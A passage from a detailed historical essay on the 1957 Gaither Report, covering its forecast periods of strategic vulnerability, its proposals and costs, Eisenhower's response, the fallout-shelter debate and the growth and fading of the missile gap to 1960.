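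If Sprague's account is right, LeMay had confirmed the panel's finding, and his SAC was the first-strike force that RAND had warned about. LeMay's confidence also depended on learning of an attack before it began, and the panel wrote that there was "no assurance" of such warning. Yet Sprague said he was relieved, because the state of SAC alarmed him so much that he was glad its commander was willing to break the rules. He did not report LeMay's remark in Washington.

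### The timetable

The report's first appendix divides the future into four periods. According to its heading, it shows what would happen under "our present programs and assumed Russian programs". The panel knew what the American programs were but had to guess at the Soviet ones.

In **Period A**, from 1957 to 1959 or early 1960, either side could almost completely disarm the other's bomber force in a surprise attack. The panel thought the United States could easily fix this weakness by putting SAC on alert. It could then carry out a decisive attack even if the Soviets struck first, and this "could be the best time to negotiate from strength", since the American position might never be as strong again. This was a window of opportunity of the kind the Killian Panel had described, and the Gaither panel expected it to close in about two years.

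In **Period B**, from 1959 or early 1960 to 1961 or 1962, the Soviets would probably have a significant number of ICBMs and the United States would not. American radars could not yet detect a missile attack, and SAC's bases would still be unprotected. Soviet missiles could disarm SAC, and then Soviet bombers could attack the rest of the country at their leisure. The panel called this "a very critical period", and the rest of the report is largely a plan for getting through this window of vulnerability.

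In Period C, from 1961 or 1962 to the early 1970s, both sides would have many ICBMs. The panel assumed that by then the United States would have a reliable warning system, protected missile bases and a large part of SAC ready to leave in 7 to 22 minutes. Even so, an attack by either side could be decisive if the other had not built fallout shelters for its whole population.

In **Period D**, from the early 1970s onwards, the panel expected missiles to land within thousands of feet of their targets instead of within several miles, and the contest between attack and defence to have "no end". It expected an "extremely unstable equilibrium", in which a temporary technical advance could let one country come close to annihilating the other.

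The evidence for Period A was much stronger than the evidence for Period B. The panel knew how exposed SAC was in Period A and had good reason to think that an alert would help. Period B depends on the Soviets having built enough ICBMs by 1959 to hit every SAC base almost at once, and the panel had no evidence that they were building them in quantity. The panel's date was a year or two earlier than the intelligence agencies had estimated in March 1957. The wording also grew firmer between the main text, where the Soviets "may be able" to attack with ICBMs by 1959, and the timetable, where they "will probably" have a significant capability by then.

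The panel treated even a shortage of Soviet bombers as a sign of danger. It noted that the Soviets had recently produced few long-range jet bombers and did not seem able to refuel their medium ones in the air, and concluded that they were probably taking a calculated risk and moving much of their effort into long-range missiles. This was a sensible guess, and the Soviets did give missiles priority, but a lack of bombers is poor evidence for large numbers of missiles.

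The panel presented Period B as what would probably happen if the United States carried on as it was. This weakens the defence offered by George Runkle, an Army historian, who treats the report as a model of worst-case planning in War Room, the online journal of the US Army War College. Runkle also credits the timetable with foreseeing the crises over Berlin and Cuba between 1961 and 1963. That is generous, because a quarrel over Berlin is very different from the danger the panel described, a Soviet missile attack that disarms SAC.

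### What the panel asked for

The panel rated its proposals to protect the Strategic Air Command and enlarge the American missile force as "highest value" and its proposals to protect civilians as "somewhat lower than highest value."

| Measure | Existing plan or position | Panel's proposal | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC bombers able to leave within the warning time | Few | Possibly 500 | Highest value |
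| Blast shelters for SAC aircraft | None | For a large part of the force | Highest value |
| ICBMs (Atlas and Titan) | 80 | 600, by mid-1963 | Highest value |
| IRBMs (Thor and Jupiter) | 60 | 240, overseas by the end of 1960 | Highest value |
| Submarines with Polaris missiles | 6 by 1965 | About 18 | Highest value |
| Fallout shelters | No national programme | For the whole population, at about $25 billion | Lower |
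| Defence of cities against ICBMs | Research | Installation as early as possible | Lower |

Much of the first group came directly from RAND's 1956 list. The panel went further on missiles, and it justified the big increases as a way "to match Russia's expected early ICBM capability", whereas RAND had cared about how many weapons would survive an attack. The panel applied the same concern to the ICBMs, wanting all but the first few on protected bases, and it liked Polaris because submarines could move and hide. But it asked for no protection for the 240 liquid-fuelled IRBMs it wanted to rush to overseas bases within three years, though the Soviets would have had good reason to destroy them first.

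The Gaither Report based its case for shelters partly on casualty estimates. In the panel's middle scenario, 2,500 megatons fall on military targets and cities, and about half of an unprotected population become casualties. Fallout shelters for everyone would prevent nearly half of those casualties, perhaps fifty million. Unlike blast shelters, they would work without warning, because fallout takes one to five hours to arrive. Blast shelters could cut casualties to about 10 per cent of the population, but they would cost another $20 to $30 billion and nobody yet knew enough to design them, so the panel proposed a year of research first.

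McCloy told Eisenhower the shelters would cost around $100 for each life they might save. Based on the panel's own numbers, the cost per life saved appears to be about $500. McCloy may have quoted the cost per person sheltered, since $25 billion divided among the 200 million people the panel planned to shelter is $125 each.

The panel also thought that shelters would strengthen deterrence. If Americans had no protection, the Soviets and America's allies might doubt that the United States would use SAC unless it was itself attacked. This is the weakest of the panel's arguments, since a rival might think that a country able to survive a nuclear war was preparing to start one. The Joint Committee on Defense Production noted that objection in 1976.

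The panel listed the cost for each year in billions of dollars. The last column shows what would have happened to the federal budget if Congress had left taxes unchanged.

| Fiscal year | Highest value | Lower | Total | Budget surplus or deficit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 2.87 | 1.86 | 4.73 | −1.73 |
| 1960 | 4.56 | 4.38 | 8.94 | −4.24 |
| 1961 | 5.04 | 6.88 | 11.92 | −5.32 |
| 1962 | 3.65 | 6.01 | 9.66 | −1.16 |
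| 1963 | 2.97 | 6.00 | 8.97 | +1.53 |
| Five years | 19.09 | 25.13 | 44.22 | −10.92 |

At its peak in 1961 the programme would have added nearly a third to a defence budget of $38 billion. The panel argued that the country could afford it. Defence would have taken about 10 per cent of output that year, compared with 14 per cent during the Korean War and 41 per cent at the height of the Second World War. The panel acknowledged that the programme would require higher taxes, more debt, cuts elsewhere in government, measures against inflation and probably slower highway building. The small deficits in the table rest on the assumption that the economy would grow without a recession.

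The numbers were less precise than their decimal places suggest. According to the Council's briefing note, Killian said that they showed orders of magnitude. The note adds that the total leaves out $17 billion of further measures that might prove necessary. The shelters alone would have cost about $25 billion, almost the whole cost of the second group, although that group also included air defence and missile defence for cities. Presumably some of the shelter spending fell outside the five years.

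Other proposals cost little or came without a cost estimate. The panel wanted the secretary of defence to have his own staff and a more direct line of command to the forces, because quarrels between the services were slowing decisions on new weapons. It also asked for larger forces for limited wars, nuclear weapons for NATO under American custody in peacetime, and a campaign to educate the public. Eisenhower accepted some of the programme but refused most of the spending.

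### What the panel did not know

The report does not estimate how many ICBMs the Soviets would have in 1959 or at any later date, although its most alarming conclusion depends on those missiles. It refers only to a "significant" capability. The Council's briefing note two months later gives a figure of 100. The omission made the warning hard to disprove and left other people to supply the numbers.

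Allen Dulles (1957), in *Memorandum From the Director of Central Intelligence*, compared the report with what he had told a Senate subcommittee in November. He found that, apart from a few items, his testimony had contained all the report's significant statements about Soviet capabilities. But he had described Soviet forces by themselves, while the panel had compared them with American forces and added the timetable. So the panel's own contribution on the Soviet side was a judgement about what the agencies' estimates meant.

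The panel was more candid about this in some places than in others. In a footnote to its list of Soviet weapons, it conceded that none of the numbers "can be precisely known" but insisted that their approximate size was well established. Five pages later it admitted that it had too few solid facts. Both statements could be true of bombers and submarines, which the Soviets had been building for years, but only the second was true of ICBMs.

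The Gaither Report asked for better intelligence, and for the government to use every means it already had "even if some risks have to be taken". This probably meant more flights over the Soviet Union. Sprague had sat on the steering committee of the Killian Panel when Edwin Land of Polaroid proposed the aircraft that became the U-2, and he later credited the U-2 with showing where the Soviet missiles were. This request turned out to be among the panel's best advice. But the panel gave no cost or date for it, while writing that the risk would be unacceptable if the country failed "to act at once" on its defences. The panel did not suggest spending first on finding out whether the ICBMs existed.

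The panel ended the timetable by urging "a continuing attempt to arrive at a dependable agreement on the limitation of armaments". This advice follows from Period D, in which no amount of spending makes either side safe. The Joint Committee on Defense Production overlooked it in 1976 when it wrote that the report "entirely neglected" arms control. But the panel did not say what such an agreement should contain, and when the Council divided the report among government departments on 7 November, it asked none of them to study the idea.

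## How Eisenhower answered, November 1957 to 1958

Gaither, Sprague, Lovett, McCloy and others from the Gaither panel gave Eisenhower a summary at the White House on 4 November, and the panel briefed the full National Security Council three days later. According to the Office of the Historian's minutes of the first meeting, Eisenhower agreed that SAC needed better protection but did not believe the country was in as much danger as the panel thought.

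### Bombers, and a burden of forty years

Eisenhower told the panel that American strategic forces were probably stronger than it had indicated. Overseas bases let SAC spread out its bombers, and allied territory let the United States threaten the Soviet Union with missiles from many points around its edge. He expected aircraft to remain the main means of destruction for five years, and said the United States could deliver the greater blow during that time. The true critical period might come afterward, starting in about 1962, when the panel expected it to end.

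None of this answered the panel's main point. "The greater blow" was a count of bombers before an attack, while RAND and the panel had asked how many would be left after one. The overseas bases also helped less than Eisenhower suggested, because many were within reach of Soviet medium bombers. But he then accepted most of the practical advice that followed from the panel's point. He agreed with dispersing SAC, complained that it was going slowly, wanted its fuel and weapons protected, and thought defence money should go into the security of the striking force. He disagreed mainly about how soon Soviet missiles would become a serious threat, and on that he had the U-2 photographs, which do not come up in the minutes.

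Eisenhower worried more about how long the effort would have to last. Someone had advised him to call for a spurt of activity and not tell the public that the problem would last forty years. He thought that would be inaccurate, because the country would have to carry the load "until the Soviets change internally", which turned out to take 34 years. He said Americans would accept a heavy burden for a couple of years, but it was very hard to get them to commit to an indefinite one. Democracies could apparently do so only in a crisis, and "we do not think government by crisis is the right process." He wanted to improve the forces steadily each year.

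Eisenhower's own experience in 1957 supported the complaint. That spring he had gone "all out" in two speeches and won a great deal of popular support, but he had almost no effect on Congress, which cut his defence request from about $38 billion to less than $36 billion. After Sputnik, members of the same Congress accused him of spending too little.

### The economy and the allies

At the Council on 7 November, Eisenhower asked whether the panel was proposing to bring back economic controls. His administration had abolished the Korean War controls on wages and prices soon after taking office because it believed the economy would grow faster without them. He said that a group sitting in the Kremlin would probably adopt the panel's whole programme, whatever it did to the people, but that Americans could not. According to the Office of the Historian's minutes, he also said he had been told that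 day that fear had spread through the population, which is not what Lubell found.

McCloy replied that protecting SAC and improving air defence would probably need no controls, though shelters might. The government's economists largely agreed in January. According to their charts, described in the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 351st Meeting of the National Security Council*, the country could pay for all the "highest value" measures over five years without raising taxes and still have a surplus. Adding shelters turned the surplus into a $19 billion deficit, and the panel's further contingency measures raised the deficit to $36 billion. The president's fear for the free economy was therefore a reason to refuse shelters, but a poor reason to refuse missiles or bomber alerts.

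Eisenhower's better economic argument was that military programmes always cost more in their third, fourth and fifth years than estimated. The missile warning radar soon supported this. By April 1958 the Pentagon expected to spend about $400 million extra on the first of three stations and more than $1 billion if it built them all. Robert Cutler remarked that the panel's estimate for the radar had been very low.

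Secretary of State John Foster Dulles thought the panel had described only the military part of the contest. He said the Soviet Union had made its greatest gains between 1945 and 1950, when the United States was more powerful than it had ever been in peacetime, and no appreciable gains since, although it now had nuclear weapons. He argued that if the United States put its resources into weapons and shelters, it could lose the economic and political struggle already under way while preparing for a war that might never come. He also said that a large American shelter programme would mean writing off the European allies, who could not afford one.

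Most Soviet gains before 1950 were in countries that the Red Army had occupied in the war, so they show that a nuclear lead does not prevent every Soviet gain, but not that it would be safe to lose one. Dulles did not claim that it would be. He "most emphatically" endorsed the panel's view that the United States must at all costs keep a force able to deter the Soviets. McCloy said that even if the government carried out every defence proposal, the country would still need an imaginative foreign policy and domestic programme.

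### A Manhattan Project for missiles

McCloy told the president on 4 November that many people thought quarrels between the armed services were badly hurting the country. The Army was developing an IRBM, Jupiter, while the Air Force was developing another, Thor, as well as two ICBMs, Atlas and Titan. Some people wanted to take missiles away from the services and give them to a single organisation, as the government had done with the atomic bomb.

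Eisenhower answered that he had considered a Manhattan Project for missiles five years earlier and had been advised against it then, and again just recently. The services were so deeply involved in missile development that taking it away from them would delay or hamper the work. The minutes do not record who gave this advice or what evidence they had, but the reasoning is plausible. The Manhattan Project had little existing work to disrupt in 1942, whereas by 1957 the ICBM had had the highest national priority for two years and contractors were already building and testing the missiles. A new organisation would have spent its first months taking over their work, just before the period the panel feared.

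Eisenhower still wanted more central control. The new secretary of defence, Neil McElroy, was preparing to put all future missile development under one director. Goodpaster's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* records that in January 1958 Eisenhower said future missiles should have a central organisation, and that he would assign their use to the major field commands rather than to any one service.

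The duplication continued. On 14 November Eisenhower said he had understood that the Pentagon would develop the competing missiles only far enough to choose the best, but McElroy told him it might keep both if both worked. According to Cutler's *Briefing Note for the 353d NSC Meeting* (1958), in January 1958 the president gave the highest priority to the ICBMs, Thor, Jupiter, the Polaris submarine missile and the anti-missile missile, for both development and deployment. With so many projects at the highest priority, the ranking did not help officials decide which should come first.

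### What happened to the panel's list

The defence budget for fiscal 1959, which began in July 1958, started from a limit of $38 billion. On 11 November McElroy brought Eisenhower a list of proposed additions, and the president told him there was "nothing sacrosanct" about the figure. Eisenhower thought the two most important additions were a military pay rise and the dispersal and alert of SAC, with extra crews and hangars. He wanted the Pentagon to save at least $600 million elsewhere, for example on executive aircraft, and thought he could defend a total of about $39.5 billion (Office of the Historian).

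Three days later the services asked for much more. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 345th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957) records that Cutler and the treasury secretary informally totaled the requests at about $4.8 billion in new spending authority. The economy was weakening, and officials had lowered their forecast of tax revenue from $76 billion to about $73 billion. The president said that a deficit in one year did not worry him much, but that the country could not run deficits year after year and keep its security.

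The table shows what the administration had decided or proposed by the end of April 1958. Its main sources are two State Department documents, the January briefing note and the *Memorandum of Discussion at the 363d Meeting of the National Security Council*. Most of the sums for 1959 come from McElroy's November list.

| Measure | Panel's request | Position by April 1958 | Extra money |
|---|---|---|---|
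| SAC bombers on alert | Possibly 500 | 150 by July 1958, 355 a year later, 480 by mid-1961 | $200 million proposed for 1959, including dispersal |
| SAC bases | Wider dispersal | From 31 to 53 by mid-1961 | Part of the same sum |
| Blast shelters for SAC aircraft | A large part of the force | Refused | None |
| ICBMs by mid-1963 | 600 | 130 | No increase yet |
| IRBMs | 240 by the end of 1960 | 180 by early 1961 | $150 million proposed for 1959 |
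| Polaris submarines | About 18 | 3 budgeted, 2 more requested, perhaps 8 in all | $385 million proposed for 1959 |
| Missile warning radar | As early as possible | Greenland station by mid-1960, surveys for two others | About $400 million |
| Defence of cities against ICBMs | Early installation | Research only | $100 million proposed for 1959 |
| Fallout shelters | Whole population, $22.5 billion over five years | Research and a few prototypes | Small |

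At the 6 January meeting of the National Security Council (1958), Donald Quarles, McElroy's deputy, said that the Pentagon planned to spend perhaps half of what the panel wanted. He believed this would cover the most essential parts of the panel's proposals.

SAC's alert was the panel's clearest success. Eisenhower said on 6 January that the alert position and the power to retaliate interested him more than anything else in the report. He asked General Twining how long it would take to get fifteen B-52s off one base, and Twining said about 20 minutes under ideal conditions. In January the Pentagon expected a fifth of SAC, roughly 310 bombers, to be on 15-minute alert by mid-1960, and by April it had raised that figure to 425. Dispersal changed less, since SAC had already planned in 1956 to have 55 bases by 1962, and by April Quarles was not much encouraged by the idea of using civilian airfields.

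The alert depended on warning, and most warning of a missile attack had to come from the radar at Thule in Greenland. In January the plan was for Thule to be working in late 1959, but by April the date had slipped to mid-1960, after the start of the panel's critical period. Quarles said that Thule would give 75 per cent of the coverage of all three stations, so the Pentagon would only survey the sites in Alaska and Scotland for the time being.

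The Pentagon rejected only one of the panel's 26 recommendations outright, the blast shelters for SAC aircraft, which RAND had also wanted. It argued that shelters would protect neither the runways nor the crews from fallout, and that alert and dispersal would do more for the same money. It was cautious about several others, putting off a decision on forces for limited wars pending a study and planning anti-aircraft missiles for only 29 of SAC's 52 bases by mid-1960.

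Eisenhower's main objection to buying hundreds of missiles was that they did not yet work. In November he warned against buying large numbers before tests had proved them, and in January he wanted the Pentagon to build only as many as it thought absolutely necessary, then hold production steady until it had perfected them. On 24 April Cutler said that, as he understood it, no American IRBM or ICBM had yet made a completely successful test flight, and the president and Killian agreed. Eisenhower had divided the $454 million for Titan by the number of missiles and concluded that each firing would cost $15 million, so he hoped there would be no misses. Quarles explained that a Titan itself cost between $1 million and $2 million and that much of the rest was for bases and development.

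On 16 January Allen Dulles had given Eisenhower another reason for caution when he reported that the CIA had seen no Soviet ICBM test since early September. The president, "shooting from the hip", said the Soviets were probably having trouble, because in his experience an army tests a weapon more often as it nears completion, but Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, suggested that they might be content with the tests they had done. Eisenhower was right, since both warhead containers had broken up the previous summer.

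The increase in IRBMs had little to do with any estimate of Soviet strength. Quarles called 180 a compromise between the panel's 240 and the Pentagon's original 120, and the minimum needed for the missiles the United States planned to place in NATO countries. Eisenhower doubted the value of buying more first-generation missiles that he might have to scrap around 1960, but he approved them and said this was not the austerity programme he would have liked. At the same meeting Secretary Dulles asked whether anyone in the government ever thought about a ceiling. "Enough was enough", he said, and without a ceiling all national production would end up serving the armed forces.

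The president's advisers still believed in the window of vulnerability. Killian ended the April discussion by saying that the alert was of "the most critical importance", because the Soviet ICBM capability was evident and the protection of SAC's bases was years from completion. He and Eisenhower agreed on the alert, though they may have disagreed about how great the danger was.

### Why the shelters lost

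Shelters made up about half the cost of the panel's programme. On 4 November Gaither told Eisenhower that his group had at first been sceptical of fallout shelters and was now less so, and Goodpaster wrote in his note of the meeting that it had apparently not decided. Three days later the panel recommended a national shelter programme. Eisenhower at first ranked shelters rather low. He conceded that they might help to deter an attack, but did not see how the nation could survive as an organised society if half its industry and cities were gone.

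Leo Hoegh, the head of the Federal Civil Defense Administration, argued for shelters before the Council on 16 January. He made much the same arguments as the panel about lives saved and deterrence, compared the cost per person to a year's car insurance, and asked for $750 million to begin.

Almost everyone else at the meeting opposed him or wanted more research first. McElroy thought that taxpayers in the cities would not pay for shelters that did not protect cities, and that the public would support the programme only if the administration gave them "a terrific scare". Killian pointed out that this was partly a misunderstanding, because a fallout shelter would protect people in a city if the bombs fell somewhere else, such as on a SAC base. Secretary Dulles argued that it was hard to keep people in an offensive and a defensive mood at once, and that shelters would make them less bold. Strauss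 noted that if shelters did deter an attack, the Soviets might be tempted to strike before the Americans finished building them.

Vice President Nixon asked the Council to suppose that an attack would kill 40 million people with shelters and 60 million without. He said the country would be finished either way, and doubted that the difference would matter to the Soviets. This is a reasonable argument about deterrence, but it leaves out the value of saving 20 million lives. Eisenhower also thought that casualties on that scale meant "two wounded giants doing nothing", and wanted the planners to study a smaller disaster from which the country might recover.

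The evidence about other countries was poor on both sides. Hoegh said that several NATO members had shelter programmes, but Dulles thought these were only Second World War-type shelters. The president had heard in Europe that a large American programme would make the allies neutral, but nobody cited anything firmer than conversations. Allen Dulles admitted that the CIA's earlier estimates of Soviet shelters might have been exaggerated. His latest figure, shelter space for a sixth of the urban population, was a guess and perhaps too high, and none of that space was designed to protect against fallout.

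The Council decided not to start a national programme and recorded that cost had been "only one, but not the determining" reason. That seems accurate, since the officials responsible for the budget and the economy had all said that the decision should not rest on cost. On 27 March the Council approved research and a limited number of prototypes (State Department).

### What Sputnik produced on its own

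The administration's best-known measures of 1958 did not come from the panel. Eisenhower announced in a television address on 7 November, the evening after the Council briefing, that Killian would be his full-time science adviser. The post cost very little and gave him someone who could question the Pentagon's technical claims.

In February 1958 McElroy set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) inside the Defense Department to run military space projects and other advanced research that the services might otherwise have fought over. It started with about $520 million. By April it was also due to take over part of the work on solid rocket fuel, which would make missiles faster to launch. ARPA was the closest the government came to a central missile project, but the services kept the Atlas, Titan, Thor, Jupiter and Polaris programs.

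The National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) opened on 1 October 1958 to run civilian space research. It absorbed an older aeronautics agency with about 8,000 staff and a budget of around $100 million a year, and had roughly $330 million for its first fiscal year. The Gaither panel had not proposed a space programme. It had asked for a stronger secretary of defence and a more direct line of command, and the Defense Reorganization Act of August 1958 largely achieved both. But Eisenhower already wanted that reform. He told the panel on 4 November 1957 that he was coming to think the services should only train, supply and administer forces, which a unified staff would direct.

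Eisenhower signed the National Defense Education Act on 2 September 1958. It provided about $1 billion over four years for student loans, graduate fellowships and the teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages. Its sponsors in Congress, Senator Lister Hill and Representative Carl Elliott of Alabama, had wanted federal aid for students before Sputnik and used the alarm to pass it. At about $250 million a year, it cost a small fraction of what the Gaither panel wanted for shelters. Eisenhower called it an emergency measure that would end after four years, but Congress kept renewing it.

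## How the missile gap grew and disappeared, 1957 to 1961

Eisenhower never published the Gaither Report, and the intelligence estimates behind it were secret too, so for almost four years the public argued about missiles based on speeches, leaks and Soviet boasts. Officials who could read the estimates also disagreed with one another, and they had very little evidence.

### The warning becomes public

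William Foster, Sprague's deputy on the panel, spoke at the Army's academy at West Point in late 1957, probably in December. The text in the Committee for Economic Development's *Soviet Progress vs. American Enterprise* (1958) is dated 4 November, but Foster mentioned a Communist manifesto that came out later that month. He promised a balanced picture "without breaking security, I trust". As an example of what the country could afford, he imagined it devoting another 10 per cent of its output to the armed forces. That would have more than doubled the defence budget, far more than the panel had asked for.

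Foster also said that Soviet output, then a third of America's, would be half of it after ten years. The Soviet economy would have had to grow about four percentage points a year faster than the American one, or nearly 8 per cent a year if the American rate was 3.5 per cent. The report's wording implies much slower Soviet growth, which strengthens the suspicion that its drafter got the panel's figure wrong.

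On 20 December the Washington Post published Chalmers Roberts's account of the report. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* gives the headline as "Enormous Arms Outlay Is Held Vital to Survival". Eight days later, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *Strength of U.S.*, the president's press secretary, James Hagerty, replied that the report was still secret, that as far as he knew it held no facts that congressional committees could not already get, and that stories of present American weakness were "completely contrary to the report".

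Allen Dulles had privately reached a similar view about what Congress knew. Hagerty's denial that the country was currently weak was only partly fair, since Gaither had told Eisenhower that the Strategic Air Command was already vulnerable. Nobody outside the government could check the denial against the Gaither Report, which stayed secret until the 1970s.

Lyndon Johnson had opened hearings in the Senate's Preparedness Investigating Subcommittee on 25 November, with Edward Teller as his first witness. Johnson asked for the Gaither Report, but Eisenhower refused, arguing that a president's advisers had to be able to speak in confidence. The senators heard more than seventy witnesses, and in January 1958 they called for much of what the panel had wanted, including a more dispersed SAC and faster missile production.

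That same month the Rockefeller Brothers Fund, a family foundation, published the Rockefeller report, a study of American defence directed by Henry Kissinger, then at Harvard. The Rockefeller report warned that the United States was losing its military lead. It called for defence spending to rise by about $3 billion a year for several years, so that by the fourth year annual spending would be $12 billion higher, almost exactly the peak of the Gaither programme. Because the two groups agreed, each seemed to confirm the other's warning, though neither had counted any Soviet missiles.

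### The forecasts and the true numbers

The intelligence agencies revised their forecast of Soviet ICBMs about once a year. The table compares their main forecasts with the number of launchers the Soviet Union actually had, which analysts worked out in the 1960s from much better evidence. The 1957 and 1958 forecasts come from CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957) and the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*. The last forecast comes from the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The other forecasts and the actual numbers come from *Closing the Missile Gap*, a formerly secret history by two CIA analysts, Parkinson and Potter. Until 1960 the agencies counted missiles. After that they mostly counted launchers, because a missile in a warehouse cannot be fired at short notice.

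| Estimate | Forecast | Soviet launchers in fact |
|---|---|---|
| SNIE 11-10-57, December 1957 | Up to 10 missiles between mid-1958 and mid-1959, 100 about a year later, 500 two or three years after the first 10 | None in mid-1959, 4 in mid-1960, 38 in mid-1962 |
| NIE 11-5-58, August 1958 | 10 missiles in 1959, 100 in 1960, 500 in 1961 or 1962 | None in 1959, 4 in mid-1960 and mid-1961, 38 in mid-1962 |
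| NIE 11-8-59, February 1960 | 35 launchers in mid-1960, 140–200 in mid-1961, 350–450 in mid-1963 (Air Force: 640 in mid-1963) | 4, 4 and 91 |
| NIE 11-8-60, August 1960 | Mid-1963: 400 (Allen Dulles), 700 (Air Force), 200 (Army and Navy) | 91 |
| NIE 11-8-61, June 1961 | Mid-1961: 50–100 (majority), at least 120 (Air Force), "a few" (Army and Navy) | 4 |
| NIE 11-8/1-61, September 1961 | 10–25 launchers now, 75–125 in mid-1963 (Air Force: about 50 in mid-1961, about 250 in mid-1963) | 4 and 91 |

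The four launchers were at Plesetsk in northern Russia. The Arms Control Association uses a later count that gives only two ICBMs at the end of 1960, so even four may be too high for that year.

The American force was also small, but it was larger than the Soviet one. In August 1958 the government planned to have 24 Atlas missiles ready by 1960 and 65 by 1961, which left a frightening gap against forecasts of 100 and 500 Soviet missiles. But the first Atlas became operational in September 1959, four months before the first Soviet ICBM went on duty, and by the end of 1961 the United States had about sixty. The Arms Control Association concludes that the United States never had fewer deployed ICBMs than the Soviet Union during the years of the supposed gap.

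The Joint Committee on Defense Production was wrong when it wrote, in its 1976 foreword to the Gaither Report, that the Soviets already had a few operational ICBMs in 1957. In December of that year, U.S. intelligence agencies knew of only two probable ICBM test flights, and the warhead containers broke up on both. The first Soviet ICBM did not go on duty until January 1960.

American missiles were also doing better than newspaper readers thought. Three days before the Post printed its story, an Atlas met all its test objectives for the first time, according to *Letter From McElroy to Eisenhower*. On 19 December a Thor flew about 1,200 nautical miles and landed within about three of its target. The Atlas had flown only a fraction of its full range, which may be why Cutler told the Council in April that no American ICBM had made a completely successful flight. He said the same of the IRBMs,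 which is harder to explain given the Thor's flight.

### Where the 100 and the 500 came from

CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles* (1957) records that by December 1957 the agencies had moved up their date for the first Soviet ICBM unit from 1960 or 1961 to between mid-1958 and mid-1959. They based this on four launches, the two Sputniks and the two probable missile tests. They reasoned that the first few flights would mainly test engines, stage separation and rough guidance, so it hardly mattered whether a rocket carried a satellite or a dummy warhead.

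The Joint Staff's deputy director for intelligence dissented. He thought the flights of August and September had been rehearsals for the satellite launches and the Soviets had not begun testing a specific ICBM. He was wrong about the flights, but the majority's date was less accurate than his.

The agencies next estimated that the Soviet Union could produce missiles, build launch sites and train crews fast enough to have 100 missiles about a year after its first ten. This presumably explains the figure of 100 in the Council's briefing note of January 1958. They called 500 missiles a "substantial" force and admitted that they had chosen the number arbitrarily. In 1958 they kept both numbers but added a footnote to each saying that "they do not represent an estimate of probable Soviet requirements or stockpiles." They also wrote that they had no direct evidence that the Soviets were preparing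 to produce or deploy ICBMs.

The journalist Fred Kaplan, whose account of the missile gap Bird and Bird reprint, traces the figure of 500 to the bomber gap. American targeting studies had suggested that the Soviets would need about 500 long-range bombers to hit their targets in the United States. Air Force officers then found assumptions that would let the Soviets build that many: two shifts at the Moscow factory, a second factory later, and bombers produced in batches of ten. CIA economists saw bombers with tail numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. They concluded that the factory worked in batches of five and was producing about half as many bombers as the Air Force thought.

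That should have cast doubt on assumptions about what the Soviets wanted. After Sputnik, Kaplan writes, the Air Force changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" but kept the figure of 500. He relied heavily on interviews, but his account fits the agencies' own statement that the number was arbitrary.

Officials and politicians then treated estimates of how many missiles the Soviets could build as forecasts of how many they would build. In 1959 Neil McElroy, the defence secretary, told Congress that the Soviets "could have a 3-to-1 missile superiority in the near future". That ratio compared what the Soviets could build with what the United States planned to build. A fair comparison would have used capacity for both countries or plans for both, but nobody in Washington knew the Soviet plans.

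Howard Stoertz, a CIA officer who worked on the estimates, reviewed them in a 1968 paper included in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). He wrote that the agencies would have preferred not to forecast numbers, but defence planners needed them.

### Missing tests and Soviet boasts

By the summer of 1958 CIA scientists had noticed that the Soviets were hardly testing ICBMs. They had seen six launches, and none for some time, while the Soviets were regularly launching shorter-range missiles.

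In August Senator Symington brought Thomas Lanphier to see Allen Dulles, the CIA director. Lanphier had been Symington's assistant when Symington ran the Air Force and now worked for Convair, which built the Atlas. He told Dulles that CIA staff were hiding many more Soviet missile tests from him. An Air Force colonel looked into the claim and found nothing to support it. Lanphier's informants were most likely counting tests of shorter-range missiles.

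Lanphier still had a good argument. In Convair's experience, a missile needed at least twenty test flights before it was ready for use. If the Soviets had made only six, they could not have 100 ICBMs by 1959 or 1960, so either the test count or the forecast was wrong. Lanphier blamed the count, but the forecast was wrong, as Dulles and his staff slowly came to accept over the following months. On 29 August Symington took the same complaint to Eisenhower, who answered, without mentioning the U-2, that Symington's sources could not know everything that senior officials knew. Eisenhower had also asked Goodpaster to look into the vanished bomber gap. Goodpaster reported that it had rested on assumptions such as the existence of a second factory, which the Soviets never built.

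Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, made the agencies' job harder. On 5 February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". He also boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. When his son Sergei later asked why he exaggerated, Khrushchev replied that the number of missiles mattered less than the Americans' belief in Soviet power.

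In June 1959, CIA analysts studied Soviet statements about missiles and, according to Parkinson and Potter, accepted the claim of mass production as fact.

Soviet missile bluffing had apparently worked before, in the Suez crisis of 1956. The Soviet premier hinted that his missiles could hit Britain, though none in service could reach it. In the National Security Agency's *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960*, an analyst at the agency, which intercepts foreign communications, recalls a Royal Air Force officer saying years later that two of the four squadrons sent to attack Egypt had gone home because of the threat. This account is second-hand and may not be accurate.

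In August 1959 Dulles called in a panel of American missile builders under Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft. They had expected the Soviets to make 20 to 30 more test flights after November 1958, but the Soviets had made only 15. The panel concluded that the programme was "deliberate" rather than a crash effort, and the intelligence agencies adopted this view in their next estimates. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* from early 1960 described testing as orderly rather than on a "crash" basis.

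The agencies also assumed that the first unit, with about ten missiles, would be ready on 1 January 1960. The date was almost exactly right, because the first Soviet ICBM went on duty that month. But the agencies still expected the Soviets to deploy large numbers of the missile they were testing, the huge R-7. The agencies later worked out that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few R-7s and press on with a smaller missile that would be easier to handle.

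### January 1960: from "could" to "would"

In January 1960 Thomas Gates, who had replaced McElroy, told a House committee that there was no missile gap. He explained that the Pentagon had previously given Congress figures for what the Soviets could theoretically do, and now had an estimate of what they probably would do. This was a better way to forecast, but in an election year a lower estimate that came from a change of method looked like a trick.

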